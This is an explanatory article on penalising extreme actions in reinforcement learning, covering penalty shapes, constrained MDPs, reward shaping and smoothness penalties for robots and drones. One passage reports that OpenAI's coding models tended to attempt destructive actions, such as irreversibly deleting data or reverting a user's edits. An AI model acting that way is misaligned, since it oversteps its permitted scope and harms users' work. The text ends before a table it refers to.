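# Penalising Extreme Actions in Reinforcement Learning and Setting the Limits of Acceptable Performance

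## What are extreme actions, penalties and acceptable limits?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward over time. Engineers use the method to control walking robots and building ventilation, and to train language models that write code. Nothing in the method favours restraint, so if running a motor at full power or deleting a user's files leads to the highest reward, training pushes the agent towards doing so.

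Designers usually discourage a behaviour by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the agent does it. The penalty determines how much of that behaviour remains after training, and so sets the acceptable performance limit, which is the limit of what the designer will accept. Often nobody writes that limit down. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found that researchers widely tune rewards by trial and error, adjusting the numbers until the trained agent performs better.

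### A cart in a valley

A standard test problem, Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, shows all the parts at a small scale. A cart sits in a valley, and its motor has to get it to the top of the right-hand hill. The state is what the agent observes, here the cart's position x and velocity v. The action a is the throttle, anywhere from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). At each step the simulator computes a new velocity,

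v′ = v + 0.0015a − 0.0025 cos(3x),

and moves the cart by that amount. The last term is the pull of the slope. At its steepest it reaches 0.0025, more than the 0.0015 the motor can supply, so the cart cannot simply drive up. It has to rock back and forth to build speed.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, for instance "push in whichever direction the cart is already moving". Gymnasium gives 100 points when the cart reaches the top and subtracts 0.1a² at every step, where a is the throttle. An episode ends when the cart reaches the top or after 999 steps.

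The return is the sum of these rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, the 100 points are worth about 37 when the cart is 100 steps from the top and about 13 when it is 200 steps away. Discounting therefore rewards reaching the top sooner, which requires more throttle on this hill. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and a rule for moving between states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

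### Three senses of "extreme"

The simplest extreme action on the cart is full throttle, a = 1 or a = −1. Control theorists call a controller that uses only the two ends of its range bang-bang control, and trained agents tend towards it. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots with policies that could choose any value in the range, and on several tasks the policies consistently settled on the ends. Policies that could choose only the minimum or the maximum generally did about as well. On hardware, this behaviour adds energy and repair costs that a simulator that ignores effort leaves out.

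How abruptly an action changes is separate from how large it is. A cart that holds a = 1 for fifty steps never changes its action, while a cart that alternates between −0.1 and 0.1 changes it at every step but never exceeds a tenth of the maximum action. In heating and ventilation, rapid switching may bring minimal short-term gains while wearing out valves, dampers and variable-speed equipment, according to *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026). The remedy is to subtract from the reward a multiple of |aₜ − aₜ₋₁|, the change since the previous step, summed over all the controls. A variant uses log(1 + |aₜ − aₜ₋₁|), which tolerates an occasional large adjustment better. Either version needs the previous action as part of the state, because the reward would otherwise depend on something outside it. Penalising the rate of change is also the prevailing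 approach for four-legged and humanoid robots, as *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) reports, though designers have to balance the penalty against the task by hand. *DAMPER* (2026), which proposes a training method for smoother control, warns that a high return does not imply a well-behaved control signal.

Other actions are extreme because of their effects, even if the commands look modest. Suppose the cart's track ends at a cliff on the left. A throttle of −0.1 at the edge is small and smooth, but it destroys the cart. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's safety documentation for the coding model of that name, gives a software example in which a request as ordinary as "clean the folder" can lead to a command that irreversibly deletes data. OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits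 made by the user. In training, it therefore simulated a user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for finishing without reverting them. Rewarding restraint once per episode differs only by a constant from penalising its absence, so this reward is effectively a penalty.

### A penalty beside other ways to draw the line

All of these penalties fit one formula. The designer replaces the task reward r(s, a) with

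r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ c(s, a),

where c is the penalty term and λ (lambda) is the penalty coefficient. For the cart's throttle, c = a² and λ = 0.1. For flicker, c is the change in throttle. For the cliff, c is 1 when the cart goes over and 0 otherwise.

The terms in the formula serve different purposes. In *Athena-WBC*, a study of humanoid robots at XPENG Robotics, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate penalties that encode physical feasibility (joint limits, torque limits, foot slip) from penalties on effort and rapid change, which encode a preference for conservative control. They argue that treating all these penalties as interchangeable can suppress aggressive but feasible movements. For controllers trained on fast, dynamic motions, they kept the feasibility penalties and dropped the rest from the reward.

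A penalty is also only one of several devices for drawing a line. The figures below are illustrative, apart from the 0.1.

| Device | On the cart | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Subtract 0.1a² at each step | Anything, at a price |
| Clipping | Treat any throttle beyond ±0.5 as ±0.5 | Flip between −0.5 and 0.5 at every step |
| Per-step threshold | Require a² ≤ 0.25 at every step | The same as under clipping |
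| Expected cost budget | Keep the average total of a² per episode at or below 40 | Use full throttle for 40 steps, or half throttle for 160 |
| Ban on failure states | Never go over the cliff | Use full throttle anywhere else |

Clipping and the threshold set the same limit here only because the threshold applies to the size of the action. Unlike a fixed clip, a threshold can also vary with the state or apply to the change in throttle.

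Small differences in how a safety limit is worded can change which policies satisfy it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven versions of such a limit. One limits the expected cost at each step, and a stricter one requires the cost itself to stay under the threshold at each step with probability one. A policy that chooses at random, using full throttle a quarter of the time and no throttle otherwise, has an expected a² of exactly 0.25. It therefore satisfies a limit of 0.25 on expected cost, but breaks the stricter version on a quarter of all steps.

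Failure states are states the agent must never enter. A designer can cap the expected number of steps spent in them or the probability of ever entering one. The probability can never exceed the expected number of steps, so capping the expected number at 0.01 also caps the probability at 1%. The expected number can still be much higher than 0.01 when only the probability is capped at 1%. For example, a cart with a 1% chance of rolling into a forbidden stretch of track and then staying there for 100 steps averages one forbidden step per episode. The two caps are equivalent only at zero, where both ban failure states.

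### The constrained Markov decision process

The cost budget has a standard mathematical form. A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with one or more cost functions c₁, …, cₖ, kept separate from the reward, and a threshold dᵢ for each. The problem is to find the policy π that achieves

maximum J_r(π), subject to J_cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i,

where J_r is the expected return and J_cᵢ is the expected total of cost i. On the cart with the budget from the table, the agent looks for the highest return among policies whose total a² averages no more than 40.

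Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for training agents safely, and built a suite of simulated robot tasks around it. By default, the cost is 1 whenever the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. The suite has no cost thresholds. Ray, Achiam and Amodei think the system's human designer should set them.

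The budget's main weakness as a limit on acceptable behaviour is that it applies only to the average cost across episodes. A policy that incurs no cost in half its episodes and a cost of 80 in the other half meets a budget of 40. A designer who cares about the bad episodes can instead limit the probability that the total cost exceeds some amount, or limit the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes. Ray and colleagues treat both as extensions of the same framework.

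### Added rewards that leave the best policy alone

Designers also add terms to the reward just to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. The cart earns its 100 points only at the top, so an untrained agent that never gets there learns nothing from them. A shaping reward guides the agent along the way and is added to the true reward. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on autonomous driving and found that 13 clearly used shaping. Shaping can discourage good behaviour. One of the 13 used a penalty for lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

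One family of shaping terms cannot change which policy is best. Choose any function Φ(s) that scores states, called a potential, and at each step add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state after s. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the argument, which is a matter of cancellation. Over three steps the discounted terms add up to

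[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is bounded, the first term on the right approaches zero over a long run. In tasks that end, the designer removes this term by setting Φ to zero at the end. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return and cannot reorder the policies. The theorem also shows that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of shaping has this guarantee, apart from trivial rescaling of the reward.

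In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) gave agents in a small grid world a bonus for each step towards the goal and no penalty for steps away from it. An agent could therefore collect the bonus indefinitely by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells. They calculated that this yields a discounted return of about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as reaching the goal. In 20 runs with such a bonus, no agent learned the task.

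They also found a limit to the theorem's guarantee. A potential based on straight-line distance to the goal more than doubled deaths in lava early in training, even though falling into lava was never the best policy. Because Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, including in lava, stepping into the lava halfway along the route gave about 0.5 in shaping reward, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. This advantage later cancels out in the full return, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this.

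A penalty on the size of the action can't be written as a potential-based term, as the cart example shows. If the cart is at rest at the bottom of the valley and the agent leaves the throttle at zero for three steps, the cart stays there. If the agent instead applies 0.4, then almost exactly −0.8, then 0.4, the cart moves away, reverses and comes to rest at the same spot. Both sequences last three steps and start and end in the same state s, so any potential-based term adds the same amount to both, γ³Φ(s) − Φ(s). The action penalty is zero for the first sequence and about 0.1 × (0.16 + 0.64 + 0.16) = 0.096 before discounting for the second, a difference that no choice of Φ can produce.

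A penalty on extreme actions can change which policy is best, and the designer wants it to, because the penalty is meant to make a gentler policy beat a harsher one. Researchers have tried to widen the family of potential-based rewards, which leave the best policy unchanged. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method for converting any reward of the usual kind into a potential that depends on actions and time, and reports that later work found the conversion can change the best policy. For penalties, a conversion that worked would defeat the purpose, because the best policy would be as extreme as before.

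### A rate and a level

How much the penalty changes the best policy depends on its coefficient, λ. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Mountaincarcontinuous* does not fix λ. It uses the same cart but reports two separate rewards, −1 per step for time and −a² per step for fuel. Suppose one policy reaches the top in 100 steps at full throttle, using 100 units of fuel, and another takes 200 steps at half throttle, using 50. With a coefficient λ on fuel, the total penalty is 100 + 100λ for the full-throttle policy and 200 + 50λ for the half-throttle one. The half-throttle policy has the lower penalty once λ exceeds 2, so a designer who sets λ = 3 gets a cart that uses 50 units of fuel.

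Suppose the hill changes so that the gentle policy needs 300 steps and 75 units of fuel, while the harsh one needs the same steps and fuel as before. The gentle policy is now better only if λ exceeds 8. With λ still at 3, the best policy switches to full throttle, and fuel use doubles from 50 to 100 units even though the penalty is unchanged. With a cap of 80 units per trip, the gentle policy would have been chosen on both hills.

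Ray and colleagues make the general point that designers have no invertible map from a desired safety specification to the correct trade-off parameter that they could check before training. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the penalised quantity further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. A threshold can mark that point, whereas a fixed coefficient applies the same penalty per unit on either side of it. The coefficient sets an exchange rate, here three time steps per unit of fuel, so the amount of fuel the cart burns still depends on the hill. A limit caps fuel use directly, and the hill then determines how much extra time the cart needs to stay within it.

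## Which penalty shapes keep actions away from their limits?

The shape of a penalty determines which actions can be best, and its coefficient determines which of those is best. The cart's fuel penalty grows with the square of the throttle, so the penalty per step at half throttle is a quarter of that at full throttle. If the penalty were proportional to the absolute value of the throttle instead, the best policy would mostly alternate between full throttle and none, and no coefficient would make a steady half throttle the best choice.

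### Why unpenalised agents go to the limit

To explain bang-bang control, Seyde and colleagues draw on Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in control theory. Their analysis covers systems whose motion depends linearly on the action:

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a, with −1 ≤ a ≤ 1.

Here f describes how the state would drift by itself, and g how strongly the action pushes it. The cart has this form, because each unit of throttle adds 0.0015 to its velocity at every step, wherever it is. The reward is r(s) − c(a), a payoff for the state minus a cost for the action. Under the maximum principle, the best action at each moment maximises

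b a − c(a),

where b is the marginal value of acting, meaning the future return that one more unit of action would add. It equals g multiplied by the value of a small change in the state. If one more unit of velocity would add 1,000 points to the cart's later return, then b = 0.0015 × 1,000 = 1.5. The value of b changes as the cart moves, and it is negative whenever a push to the left would help.

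Without a penalty, the agent maximises b a alone. This is a straight line in a, so over a fixed range it is highest at one end. The best action is therefore 1 whenever b is positive and −1 whenever b is negative, however small b is. When b is zero, b a doesn't determine the action. Usually b is zero only for an instant as it changes sign, and the controller switches from one limit to the other. If b stays at zero for a while, the best control may have to switch infinitely often in a finite time, which control theorists call chattering. A simulator's time steps limit this to one switch per step.

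The derivation assumes continuous time. Seyde and colleagues note that it does not carry over directly to discrete steps, although their simulators ran at 40 to 100 steps a second, which was fast enough for it to hold approximately. The derivation also assumes that an action's effect is proportional to its size. That assumption fails for a car wheel, which loses grip under too much torque, so the best torque for accelerating can be below the maximum even without a penalty.

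Seyde and colleagues compared controllers limited to the endpoints of the action range with ordinary controllers, which drew each action from a bell curve over the whole range. They used four learning algorithms on the DeepMind Control Suite, a benchmark of simulated robots that include a running cheetah and a walking dog. The endpoint-only controllers generally did as well as the ordinary ones. The team also recorded the actions of trained ordinary controllers over 1,000 steps. On Finger (a robotic finger that spins an object), Walker (a two-legged robot) and Quadruped, the actions clustered at the ends of the range. The cart-pole task, where a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it, already includes a penalty on actions. There the controller used full force for the swing and almost none for the balancing.

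Seyde and colleagues trained endpoint controllers to copy ordinary controllers that had already finished learning. This tested whether endpoint controllers had done well only because large actions explore more widely during training, which could make up for cruder control. The copies did well on every task except the one with a humanoid, which suggests that the ordinary controllers were also relying on the endpoints.

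Trained policies do not always push actions to their limits, though. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how often trained policies used more than 95% of the available action. For a simulated humanoid in a maze, the share was 0.7% under one training method and 92.3% under another. Most of the other figures fell between 10% and 40% across eight more tasks. The maximum principle describes the best policy, but the learning algorithm affects how close an agent gets to it.

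Reaching the limit is also the easier part of bang-bang control. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) tested a change meant to help Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning algorithm, push actions closer to their bounds. On a task where bang-bang control is best, the unmodified algorithm already issued commands with a 95th percentile of about 0.97, but timing the switch between limits remained difficult.

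### The best action under each penalty

Once actions are penalised, the agent gains by taking a larger action as long as b exceeds the slope of c, the penalty added per unit of extra action. The calculations below use b = 1. A negative b gives the same results with the sign of the action reversed.

An absolute-value penalty, c = λ|a|, grows by λ with each extra unit of throttle, however much the agent already applies. If the reward before the penalty is ba, with b = 1, the total for positive a is (1 − λ)a, which is a straight line. At λ = 0.9 the line rises and full throttle is best, while at λ = 1.1 it falls and zero is best. For any b, the best action is zero if |b| is below λ and an endpoint if |b| is above it, a pattern that control theorists call bang-off-bang. Raising λ makes the agent push less often, but each remaining push is at full strength. That suits a designer who wants to save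 fuel, but not one who wants to protect a gearbox from peak torque.

A quadratic penalty, c = λa², has slope 2λa, which starts at zero and rises with the action. The agent stops where 2λa = b, so

a = b/(2λ).

With λ = 2 this is quarter throttle. The formula reaches 1 when |b| = 2λ, and for any larger |b| the best action is again at the limit. With Gymnasium's coefficient of 0.1, full throttle is therefore best whenever |b| is at least 0.2. A quadratic penalty thus prevents extreme actions only when acting matters little. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the designer wants to avoid them. If the reason is that a motor overheats at full torque, the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the motor overheats however useful the torque is.

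Seyde and colleagues checked the pattern on a pendulum that has to swing upright. The best controller used only the extreme actions when there was no action penalty, the extremes and zero (bang-off-bang) under an absolute penalty, and a continuous range of actions under a squared penalty. The best form was not always the easiest to learn. Under the absolute penalty, a controller limited to −1, 0 and 1 learned much more slowly than an ordinary one because it chose zero too often to explore well.

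Neither penalty expresses a rule such as "half throttle is fine, more is not". For that, the designer can leave actions free up to a soft limit a₀ and charge only for the excess. The linear version is

c = λ max(0, |a| − a₀).

The penalty's slope jumps from 0 to λ at the soft limit a₀. With a₀ = 0.5 and a reward of b = 1 per unit of throttle, the agent gains from more throttle up to 0.5. Beyond that, each further unit adds 1 to the reward and λ to the penalty, so the best action is exactly 0.5 for any λ above 1, whether 1.1 or 100.

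Squaring the excess gives the penalty c = λ max(0, |a| − a₀)². Its slope is zero at the soft limit a₀, so a small excess adds almost no penalty and the agent always goes somewhat past the limit. If reward rises by b per unit of action, the best action is a₀ + b/(2λ), up to the end of the range. With a₀ = 0.5 and b = 1, the best action is 0.6 for λ = 5 and 0.51 for λ = 50. The overshoot shrinks as λ grows, but no finite λ removes it.

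Unlike the squared version, the linear version is an exact penalty, which means that a finite coefficient can enforce the limit fully. For the limit to hold everywhere, λ must exceed the largest |b| the agent meets, which designers rarely know before training. They can guess high, because too large a coefficient still leaves the best action at the soft limit, whereas too large an absolute or quadratic penalty also suppresses ordinary actions. A designer who prefers the smooth, squared version can move the soft limit inwards to allow for overshoot. For example, if |b| never exceeds 1 and λ = 5, the overshoot is at most 0.1, so a soft limit of 0.4 keeps every action at or below 0.5.

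*Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) combines a soft penalty with a hard limit to protect the cable of a rotating arm that balances a pendulum. The soft penalty grows once the arm has turned more than 270°, and the hard limit at 330° ends the episode with a fixed penalty. The 60° margin leaves room for overshoot, so the arm rarely reaches the hard limit.

### Penalties that rise steeply towards the limit

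A barrier penalty becomes so steep near the limit that no value of b can carry the action all the way there. A logarithmic barrier at the end of the throttle's range is

c = −λ log(1 − |a|), with slope λ/(1 − |a|).

Setting the slope equal to b gives a best action of a = 1 − λ/b if b is larger than λ, and zero otherwise. As b grows, the best action gets closer to the limit of 1 but never reaches it. With λ = 0.25, it is 0.75 when b = 1 and 0.9975 when b = 100.

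The penalty itself does not need to become infinite. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based Constrained Robust Optimal Control*, use a cost which, for an action between −1 and 1, is

c = 2λ ∫₀ᵃ artanh(u) du,

where artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent. The slope is 2λ artanh(a), so the best action is a = tanh(b/(2λ)). For small b this is almost the same as the quadratic penalty's b/(2λ), and for large b it levels off just below 1. Li and colleagues describe the penalty as infinite at the limit, but the integral there comes to 2λ log 2, or about 1.4λ. Only the slope is infinite, and that is enough to keep the action inside.

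The table gives the best action for b = 1 under each shape, with a soft limit of 0.5 where there is one.

| Penalty | λ = 0.25 | λ = 2 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute value | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Linear above the soft limit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared excess above the soft limit | 1 | 0.75 | 0.525 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Integral of artanh | 0.964 | 0.245 | 0.025 |

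These figures treat b as fixed, but in a full task the penalty also changes b. The value of extra velocity depends on what the cart does next, including the penalties it will incur. Raising λ can change the best route up the hill, and with it the value of every push. The formulas therefore show what kinds of behaviour a penalty shape can produce, but finding the best actions still requires solving the whole task.

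Exploration noise also affects how far below the limit the agent stays. Suppose the agent chooses an average throttle m and random noise spreads the actual throttle symmetrically around it. Under the linear penalty above a soft limit, raising m adds b per unit to the reward, but the penalty subtracts λ per unit whenever the actual throttle is above the limit. The best m is therefore where the chance of exceeding the limit is b/λ. With b = 1 and λ = 2, that chance is 50% and m sits at the limit. With λ = 20 it is 5%, and if the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, m falls from 0.5 to about 0.34. A very large coefficient has no downside when the agent acts without noise, but it keeps a noisy agent's average throttle well below the limit.

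Steep barriers cause a separate problem in training. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy in proportion to slopes, so a slope that grows without bound produces excessively large updates. The logarithm is also undefined beyond the limit, where an untrained robot may well start. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, give both reasons for replacing the logarithmic barrier with a bounded one. They set limits on quantities such as joint acceleration and leave the agent free up to 70% of each limit. Between 70% and 100%, the penalty is

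φ = 1 − (1 − u)²,

where u runs from 0 at the start of this zone to 1 at the limit. Their algorithm turns φ into a chance of ending the training episode, which forfeits all later reward. For the arms, that chance is half of φ at each step. An arm joint at 85% of its limit has u = 0.5 and φ = 0.75, and so a 37.5% chance per step of ending the episode. Past the limit the chance rises further with the size of the violation.

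This barrier is steepest where it begins and flat at the limit, the reverse of a logarithmic barrier. In terms of b a − c(a), the sudden slope at 70% of the limit works like the kink in an exact penalty, so an agent that stays within the limit should settle near the start of the zone. An agent deep inside the zone gets little signal to leave it. When Panchal and colleagues raised the exponent from 2 to 6, which makes most of the zone nearly flat, violations became rarer, but the error in following the commanded speed rose from 0.30 to 0.38 metres per second. Starting the zone at 50% of the limit made training collapse.

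### Penalties on changes between actions

Squaring also matters when the penalty is on changes in the action. Suppose the cart's throttle has to go from 0 to 1. A penalty on the absolute change, λ|aₜ − aₜ₋₁|, totals λ whether the throttle jumps once or takes ten steps of 0.1. It discourages moving back and forth but gives no reason to move gradually. A penalty on the squared change totals λ for the jump but only 0.1λ for the ten steps, so it favours gradual changes.

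Some designers add a penalty on the second difference, aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂, which measures how much the change in action differs from one step to the next. It is zero along a steady ramp and nonzero where the ramp starts and stops. For a throttle that flips between −1 and 1 at every step, the first difference has size 2 and the second has size 4, so the extra term penalises rapid oscillation most heavily.

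A bounded penalty can deter small changes in action but allow large ones. In *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy …*, a study of four-rotor drones (quadrotors), Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) reward smoothness with λe^(−Δ), where Δ is the size of the change. This is equivalent, up to a constant, to a penalty of λ(1 − e^(−Δ)), which never exceeds λ. Suppose that λ = 2 and each unit of change in throttle earns the agent 1 point. A change of 0.5 then earns 0.5 but incurs a penalty of 0.79, so the agent avoids it. A full reversal from −1 to 1 earns 2 and incurs a penalty of only 1.73, so the agent makes it. A linear penalty with the same coefficient would have prevented both.

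There can still be good reasons for a bounded reward. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with an algorithm that scales down the reward whenever the robot breaks a limit. Halving a penalty of −2 turns it into −1, so a jerky movement would be penalised less when it also breaks a limit. The team avoided this by writing the smoothness term and similar terms as positive rewards that the robot can lose.

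With any of these penalties, the best action can depend on the previous one, so the policy needs the previous action as an input. Consider two carts with the same position and velocity, whose last throttles were 1 and −1. Full throttle to the right leaves the first cart's throttle unchanged, so it incurs no smoothness penalty, but it changes the second cart's throttle by 2. Their best actions may therefore differ, but a policy that receives only position and velocity has to treat them alike. Seyde and colleagues add the previous action to the state for this reason. A penalty on the second difference requires the previous two actions. The pendulum controller in *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* receives its last three actions, mainly because its motor responds late and earlier commands may still be taking effect.

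Chen and colleagues found that giving the policy its own past actions as an extra input made tracking slightly worse in simulation. They suggest this is because the input keeps changing as the policy changes during training. Even if the best policy needs the previous action, an agent may learn a good policy more easily without it.

Designers can also smooth the policy's commands with a filter. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* points out that such a filter makes a robot respond much less to disturbances. A penalty still lets the agent react sharply when doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

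### What the penalties did in simulation

Seyde and colleagues added penalties on the size of actions, on changes in them, and on both, to the Walker and Quadruped tasks. Ordinary controllers then used smaller and smoother actions. The researchers tested whether these gentler gaits were also more robust by slowing the control rate and making sensor readings noisy, late, frozen or missing. The penalties improved robustness only slightly. On Quadruped, the penalised controllers also scored lower on the unpenalised reward. When rewards were rare, penalties on action size kept ordinary controllers from learning the task at all.

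In other simulations, smoother actions also came with worse task performance, though the size of the loss varied. Panchal and colleagues compared a humanoid trained with a penalty on the first difference to one trained with penalties on the first and second differences. Using both penalties reduced the average rate of change of the arm commands from 4.57 to 1.72 radians per second, and that of the leg commands from 11.99 to 5.92. The error in following the commanded speed rose only from 0.28 to 0.30 metres per second, so most of the abrupt movement had contributed little to walking.

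Smoothness penalties reduced performance more when the motions were fast and varied. When Jiang and colleagues removed these penalties from their humanoid's reward, it succeeded more often at following motions it had not trained on, but their measure of action change rose from 0.54 to 1.46 and their measure of jerkiness from 0.49 to 2.01. They recovered some of the smoothness without putting the penalties back into the reward. One method was to add a term to the policy network's training that discourages abrupt changes in its output. This lowered action change to 0.85 and kept much of the improvement in tracking.

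A moderate penalty can improve the success rate. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) varied the weight on coherence between successive actions in a furniture-assembly task. As the weight rose, motion became steadily smoother. The success rate rose at first, then fell because a heavily penalised robot could no longer make the corrections that assembly needs.

### What they did on physical robots

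The slight gain in robustness that Seyde and colleagues measured probably understates the benefit of a smoothness penalty on hardware. They disturbed sensing and timing, but their simulated motors still followed every command. Chen and colleagues observe that a policy in simulation can cut thrust from maximum to zero in one step without immediate trouble. A real quadrotor cannot follow such a command and may become unstable.

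They tested this on the Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor, using policies trained in simulation and flown without further adjustment. The quadrotor had to follow a figure of eight at peak speeds of 0.6, 1.6 and 2.5 metres per second. For each way of encouraging smooth flight, they searched for the best settings and measured the average distance from the target path in metres.

| Method | Slow | Normal | Fast |
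|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on change in action | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.051 |
| Penalty on size of action | 0.044 | 0.066 | 0.110 |
| Penalty on jerk (rate of change of acceleration) | 0.024 | 0.047 | Failed |
| Clipping large actions | 0.035 | 0.077 | 0.310 |
| Smoothing filter | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The penalty on change did best at every speed, even in its bounded form. One likely reason it did better than the penalty on size is that a quadrotor needs constant thrust to stay in the air, and only the penalty on size penalises that thrust. Clipping had about twice the error of the penalty on change on the slow course and about six times its error on the fast one, where the quadrotor needed the large actions that clipping had removed.

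Chen and colleagues also varied the coefficient λ. They had scaled the task and smoothness rewards to the same range, so λ was the weight of smoothness relative to the task. At λ = 0.2, some of the fast flights failed. Values above 0.4 made the aircraft less agile and its tracking less accurate, and they settled on 0.4. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) similarly raised the penalty on action change and relaxed the tracking terms for the policies that flew on a real aircraft.

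Finding such a value normally requires training a new policy for each candidate. *AMOR* (2025) avoids this by making the reward weights an input to the policy. Each training episode uses a different random set of weights, and after training an operator can change the weights while the robot is moving. With equal weights, the joints of a two-legged robot performing a dance jittered much more than in simulation. Raising the weight on smoothness, which covers torque, joint acceleration and changes in action, reduced the jitter and brought the real motion closer to the simulated one.

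In *AMOR*, no fixed set of weights was enough for a double pirouette. The robot needed a high weight on matching velocity at the start, to build up spin, and a high weight on smoothness at the end, to come out of the turn. Finding this schedule took about a day on the robot, while training a single policy took five days. Coefficients also carried over poorly between bodies. Before applying the adjustable weights, *AMOR* multiplies the squared change in action by 0.00001 for its simulated humanoid and by 1.5, which is 150,000 times as large, for the robot.

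A single coefficient can also suit some parts of a body and not others. Panchal and colleagues argue that a humanoid's legs have to react quickly to uneven ground while its arms should stay steady, so they set much tighter limits on the arms. On a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, their method reduced the average rate of change of the arm commands to 0.10 radians per second, from 0.25 under the two smoothness penalties. The leg figures were almost equal, at 1.03 and 1.04. The separate limits seem to account for most of the improvement in the arms. In simulation, they lowered the arm figure from 1.72 to 0.83 on their own, and adding the bounded barrier lowered it to 0.65.

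Penalties on effort involve a similar choice of weight. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) further trained one controller, for a robot that climbs steps with both air and ground actuation, using five weights on energy. In episodes where the robot climbed one step, average energy use fell from 740 joules with no penalty to 658 at a weight of 4 and 505 at a weight of 8. Reliability fell mostly at the lower weights, then held steady until the penalty became large. With a weight of 4, the physical robot cleared both steps in 8 of 10 trials.

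*LoComposition* (2026) found the same trade-off in a four-legged robot, where a heavier penalty on mechanical power made walking more efficient but left the robot less able to cross difficult ground. A robot that attempts less also uses less energy, which complicates measuring how much energy an effort penalty saves. The stair-climbing comparison avoids this problem by counting only episodes in which the robot climbed the same number of steps.

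## How large must a penalty for failure be?

A designer can accept some effort in return for progress, but no amount of progress makes up for the cart going over a cliff. To enforce a limit like this, the penalty must be so large that the best policy never incurs it. When the system moves predictably, a finite penalty can be large enough. The size needed depends mainly on how long failure can take once it has become unavoidable.

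### When failure becomes unavoidable

Suppose the cliff is at x = −1.2. A cart at −1.15 that is moving left at 0.03 per step will go over the edge on the third step whatever the agent does, because full throttle to the right and the pull of the slope together slow it by just under 0.004 per step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls such a state irrecoverable, meaning that every sequence of actions from it leads to a failure state, though it is not one itself. The paper's example is a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time, even if it brakes at once.

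The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) takes the term from viability theory, which studies systems that have to stay within limits. To be safe, a controller has to stay inside the kernel. If it only checks whether its next state is a failure, it can still enter an irrecoverable state, from which every policy eventually fails.

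Designers can usually list the failure states, such as a fall or a collision. Finding the kernel is harder, because it depends on how the system moves. With a penalty, the designer only has to mark the failure states, and the agent has to learn the edge of the kernel during training.

### A charge that is always large enough

In Thomas and colleagues' setup, a system that fails stays in the failure state, and the agent receives −C at every later step. An action is unsafe if it leads to a failure state or an irrecoverable state. Their lemma shows how large C must be by comparing the best possible outcome of an unsafe action with the worst possible outcome of a safe one.

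They assume that failure follows within H steps. Until then the agent earns at most r_max per step, the highest reward in the task, and afterwards it loses C per step. The discounted total after an unsafe action is therefore at most

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay in the kernel forever. Even if it earns only the lowest reward, r_min, at every step, its total is at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is better whenever the first total is below the second, which gives

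C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

If C meets this condition, the best action in every state of the kernel is safe, so the best policy never fails. The table applies this condition to rewards between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.99.

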